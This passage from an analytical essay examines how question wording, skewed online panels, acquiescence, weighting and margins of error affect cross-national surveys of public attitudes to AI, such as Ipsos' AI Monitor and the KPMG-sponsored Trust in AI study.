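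The cut-off is the same everywhere, though, so it can't explain why Japan's gap is so much larger than the overall one (61% worried, 53% nervous). The AI uses that respondents read about could matter. For example, the text on human resources AI described a system that predicts which employees are most likely to quit. That might worry someone who is relaxed about AI products in general.

A third survey makes that unlikely to be the main explanation. In its survey for Google in September and October 2025, Ipsos asked people in 21 countries whether AI made them more excited or more concerned. The question described no particular system and offered four answers, two leaning towards excitement and two towards concern. In Japan, 55% chose one of the two concerned answers, the same share as in Britain.

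| Country | Nervous, AI Monitor 2025 | Leaning towards concern, Google–Ipsos 2025 | Average worry out of 5, Trust in AI 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | 55% | 3.1 |
| Great Britain | 61% | 55% | 2.9 |
| United States | 64% | 66% | 3.0 |
| India | 65% | 31% | 2.8 |

(The Trust in AI scores cover the three AI uses common to both waves and, for Britain, the whole United Kingdom.)

Japan is by far the least nervous of the four countries in the AI Monitor but the most worried in the Trust in AI study. India is the most nervous in the AI Monitor and the least worried in the other two surveys. Only the AI Monitor asks people to agree or disagree with a statement. Japanese respondents may be less inclined to agree with statements in general, or the Japanese word for "nervous" may describe a stronger feeling than the word for "worried". These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

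When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific risks such as job loss and cyberattacks in the Trust in AI study, Japan tied with China for the lowest average concern of the 47 countries, so that study does not show a uniformly anxious Japan either. The AI Monitor result is poor evidence that the Japanese are calm about AI. The weak correlation across countries between nervousness and trust in government deserves similar caution because it relies on the same question.

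### Who answers an online survey

Online panels miss people who are not on the internet, and many people in poorer countries are not. Ipsos describes 15 of its 32 national samples in 2026 as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population.

The Trust in AI study has the same problem. In its Indian sample, 87% of respondents have a university degree, but only a small minority of Indian adults do. The share is 82% in the Egyptian sample and 78% in the Nigerian one, compared with 31% in the German one. People over 65 are underrepresented in eight countries' samples. In Slovenia, they make up 11% of the sample when they should make up 27%. The UAE sample is 68% male, but this is less of a flaw than it looks because men are a large majority of the country's residents, owing to migrant workers.

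How a survey company recruits people can also affect comparisons between rich countries. For the Google survey, Ipsos used its KnowledgePanel in the United States, which it recruits by contacting randomly chosen addresses, and mostly ordinary online panels elsewhere. In that survey, 40% of Americans had used generative AI in the past year, compared with 52% of Canadians and 56% of Britons. In the Trust in AI study, which used the same panel company in all three countries, 53% of Americans used AI at least every few months, compared with 50% of Canadians and 52% of Britons. The questions differ, but the American figure in the Google survey was probably lower partly because the American sample was more representative.

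Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge the skew and checked whether it could explain their results. When they compared countries, and advanced economies with emerging ones, while controlling for age and education, the pattern of differences did not change. This is evidence that the contrast between countries like India and Finland is not simply a contrast between graduates and non-graduates.

But such controls cannot supply the views of people missing from the sample. Only 1% of the Indian sample, about ten people, left school at or before the lower secondary level. An adjustment for education must either rely heavily on those ten or assume that schooling affects attitudes in India as it does elsewhere. The controls also leave out other differences between panel members and the public, such as living in a city or being interested in technology. Stanford HAI warns that Nigeria's urban, educated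 sample may overstate how much contact the country's workers have with AI. The check tests whether countries differ and does not correct the published percentages.

The skew towards affluent or young people probably lowers the share of respondents who say that AI needs regulation. High earners are about 20 percentage points less likely than others to say so, and young adults are less likely to say so than older people.

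However, the error is probably modest. If high earners' share of a sample were 20 percentage points higher than their share of the population, the national figure would be about four points too low. Leaving older people out of Slovenia's sample would lower its figure by one to three points. India's 48% is below even the 54% for high earners across the study, so an affluent sample alone is unlikely to explain it. The income and age differences come from pooled data for all 47 countries, so they may partly reflect where the high earners and young people live.

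People who have barely heard of AI may give a neutral answer when asked whether to regulate it, so a sample with more of them could have fewer opponents of regulation without having more supporters.

### Habits of answering

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, is stronger in some countries than in others, and often stronger among people with less education. If 10% of a country's respondents agree out of politeness or haste, the survey will overstate how nervous people there are about AI, how excited they are about it and how much they trust their government.

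A comparison between countries therefore needs measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Survey methodologists usually distinguish three levels:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every country, so they seem to measure the same concept.
- **Metric invariance:** a one-point rise in the answer reflects the same change in attitude everywhere, which makes it safe to compare correlations.
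- **Scalar invariance:** people with equal attitudes also start from the same score, which makes it safe to compare national averages.

Researchers usually test for these by fitting one statistical model to several countries at once and checking whether the fit worsens when they force the countries to share the same parameter values. This requires several questions about the same concept. The four statements on perceived adequacy would allow such a test, but the single statement on the need for regulation and the AI Monitor's single statement on nervousness would not.

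Back-translation reduces the problem. Gillespie and colleagues also report that all their multi-question measures were reliable, scoring .81 to .96 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means the answers are perfectly correlated. But answers can be correlated within both Finland and India even if Indians choose "agree" more readily than Finns.

India's results allow a rough test of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. Acquiescence should put India near the top on every agree-or-disagree question. India is at the top for the share who think current AI regulation is adequate (73%), but at the bottom for the share who think regulation is needed (48%), so acquiescence can't explain the low figure.

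Subtracting one figure from the other removes the effect of any answering habit that raises both by the same amount. In India, the share who agree that the rules are adequate is 25 points higher than the share who agree that regulation is needed. In Finland, it is 63 points lower. That contrast is too large to put down to differences in politeness, although India's 73% may still be inflated.

The report's unusually low average scores for the need for regulation weaken this test. They fit a three-point coding, but they would also fit a statement worded in reverse, such as "regulation is not needed", with disagreement counted as support. Indian respondents who agreed out of habit would then lower the country's measured support for regulation and raise the perceived adequacy of regulation, so acquiescence could explain both results. The report prints the statement with positive wording, which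 favours the three-point explanation, but only the original questionnaire would settle the question.

### What an international average represents

Counting countries equally can give a very different result from counting people equally. India and Finland, the two extremes on the need for regulation, show how much this matters. With equal weights, their average is (48 + 86) ÷ 2 = 67%. With about 1.45 billion people in India and 5.6 million in Finland, the average weighted by population is:

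(48 × 1,450 + 86 × 5.6) ÷ 1,455.6 ≈ 48%

Weighting can reverse a conclusion. If the two countries are weighted equally, an average of 67% say regulation is needed and 48% consider current rules adequate, so more people seem to want rules than to be satisfied with them. Weighting by population changes these averages to 48% and 73%.

The effect across all 47 countries is smaller. India has about 30% of their combined population, so if the other 46 averaged 70%, the population-weighted average would be about 64% instead of 70%. The weighted average would in principle represent the combined population better, but nearly a third of it would depend on about 1,000 mostly university-educated Indians, and neither method of averaging corrects for a skewed sample.

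Equal weighting also makes an average sensitive to which countries take part. Suppose 30 countries average 50% one year. Before the next survey, two countries at 30% drop out and two at 65% replace them. The average rises to 52.3% even if opinion in every country stays the same.

Averages reported from the AI Monitor probably differ because they cover different countries. Ipsos published a 2025 average of 53% for nervousness, while Stanford HAI gives 52%. Stanford HAI also gives the rise since 2024 as two points in one passage and three in another. It notes that Ipsos supplied 2025 data for China that may not appear in Ipsos' own reports. Nervousness in China was below 50%, so including China could account for the lower average.

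The Trust in AI studies expanded from 17 to 47 countries, so their overall averages are not directly comparable. In the 2024–25 wave, an average of 43% of respondents across all 47 countries considered AI regulation adequate, but only 40% did across the 17 countries that also took part in 2022. A reader who compares the 2022 average with the 47-country average could mistake this three-point difference, which comes from the added countries, for growing satisfaction.

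### Changes larger than chance

Ipsos gives a margin of about ±3.5 percentage points for a country with 1,000 respondents and ±5 for one with 500. These margins are a little wider than those for purely random samples of the same size. At these margins, 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as a purely random sample of 780.

A change from one year to the next has a wider margin, because both surveys contain error. For independent samples, the margin of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

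- 1,000 people each year: √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points
- 500 people each year: √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people excited about AI rose by seven points in South Africa and four in Belgium, and fell by eight in Germany. Belgium's rise is within the margin of error for a change between years, whether the samples are 500 or 1,000 people, so it could easily be chance. Germany's fall exceeds the margin for both sample sizes. South Africa's rise would be convincing with 1,000 respondents, but Ipsos interviews only about 500 people there, and the rise is about equal to the margin for samples of that size. Rounding adds to the doubt, because a reported rise of seven points could be anything from just over six to just under eight.

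Even Germany's result needs some caution. Margins of this kind usually give a false positive in about one comparison in 20, so among 30 countries one or two will seem to have changed when they have not. A reader who searches a table for the largest change is likely to find one of these. The same margins apply to the gap between two countries in a single year, so a difference of a few places in a ranking often doesn't reflect a real difference in opinion.

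Gillespie and colleagues apply a stricter standard to trends, reporting a change only if one that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. For a percentage near 50%, a change within one country must be about nine points to qualify. Germany's ten-point fall in perceived adequacy meets this standard.

An average of 30 countries is much less noisy than one country's figure, because national errors partly cancel out. The margin of error on its yearly change is a little over one point. But margins of error don't account for bad translations, skewed panels or changes in the list of countries, and these matter more than chance for an international average.

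### The alternatives a question offers

Support for regulation depends on what people think they would give up for it. The Trust in AI statement mentions no trade-off, and 70% agreed with it. The Google–Ipsos survey asked people to choose between two priorities. In Stanford HAI's wording, 41% chose "protecting industries through regulation" and 58% chose "advancing science, medicine, and other fields".

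These results are compatible, because someone can want safety rules for AI and still prefer medical progress to sheltering established industries. The Google–Ipsos question doesn't cover protecting people from unsafe or unfair AI, a goal of much AI regulation. Ipsos describes the result fairly precisely, as a preference for advancement over protecting affected industries. Stanford HAI gives its chart the broader title "AI innovation vs. AI regulation", which could lead readers to think that most people oppose regulating AI.

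The two questions produced very different results in India. It ranks last on the need for regulation, yet 54% of Indian respondents chose regulation in the Google–Ipsos survey, the highest share of any country in Stanford HAI's chart. Indians may worry about disruption to their industries but see less need for rules on AI itself.

Asking whether regulation will go too far or not far enough is more balanced, and can show doubt and opposition that a single statement that regulation is needed can hide. When a survey asked Americans this about federal AI rules, 41% expected too little regulation, 27% expected too much, and more than a third were unsure, according to Stanford HAI.

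The answer options can also change the overall mood a survey finds. The Google–Ipsos survey made people lean one way, and 53% leaned towards excitement and 46% towards concern. Pew's survey from the same year let people answer "equally", and Poushter and colleagues found more people concerned than excited. The two surveys also covered different countries, so the answer options may not explain the whole difference.

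### Who pays for the surveys

Google develops AI and would benefit from evidence that people value progress over regulation, which is a good reason to read the wording of the trade-off question before quoting the result. Google's interest doesn't show that it chose the question or influenced the answers.

KPMG has a different interest. It advises organisations on adopting and governing AI, so it benefits if companies believe that the public distrusts AI and that better governance would help. KPMG's *The age of Intelligence* (2025) presents the survey findings alongside "KPMG insights". *Trust, Use and Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Australian summary by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, includes small print about the "services described herein".

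The university team controlled the research, which makes bias towards the sponsor less likely than if KPMG had run the survey itself. Some of the published results are also unfavourable to KPMG's business. Of the eight assurances that might make people more willing to trust an AI system, approval by an independent third party came last, at 74%. Checking other organisations' systems is the kind of work that KPMG sells, so a team favouring its sponsor would have had reason to play down that result.

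Even when universities control a survey, its sponsor can affect which topics it covers, and KPMG advisers commented on this study as it developed. The questionnaire includes many questions about assurances that might increase trust in AI, but its statement on regulation doesn't cover what people would give up to have it. The researchers may have had good academic reasons for those choices, but as a result the study produces plenty of evidence for better AI governance and little about what the public would give up for it.
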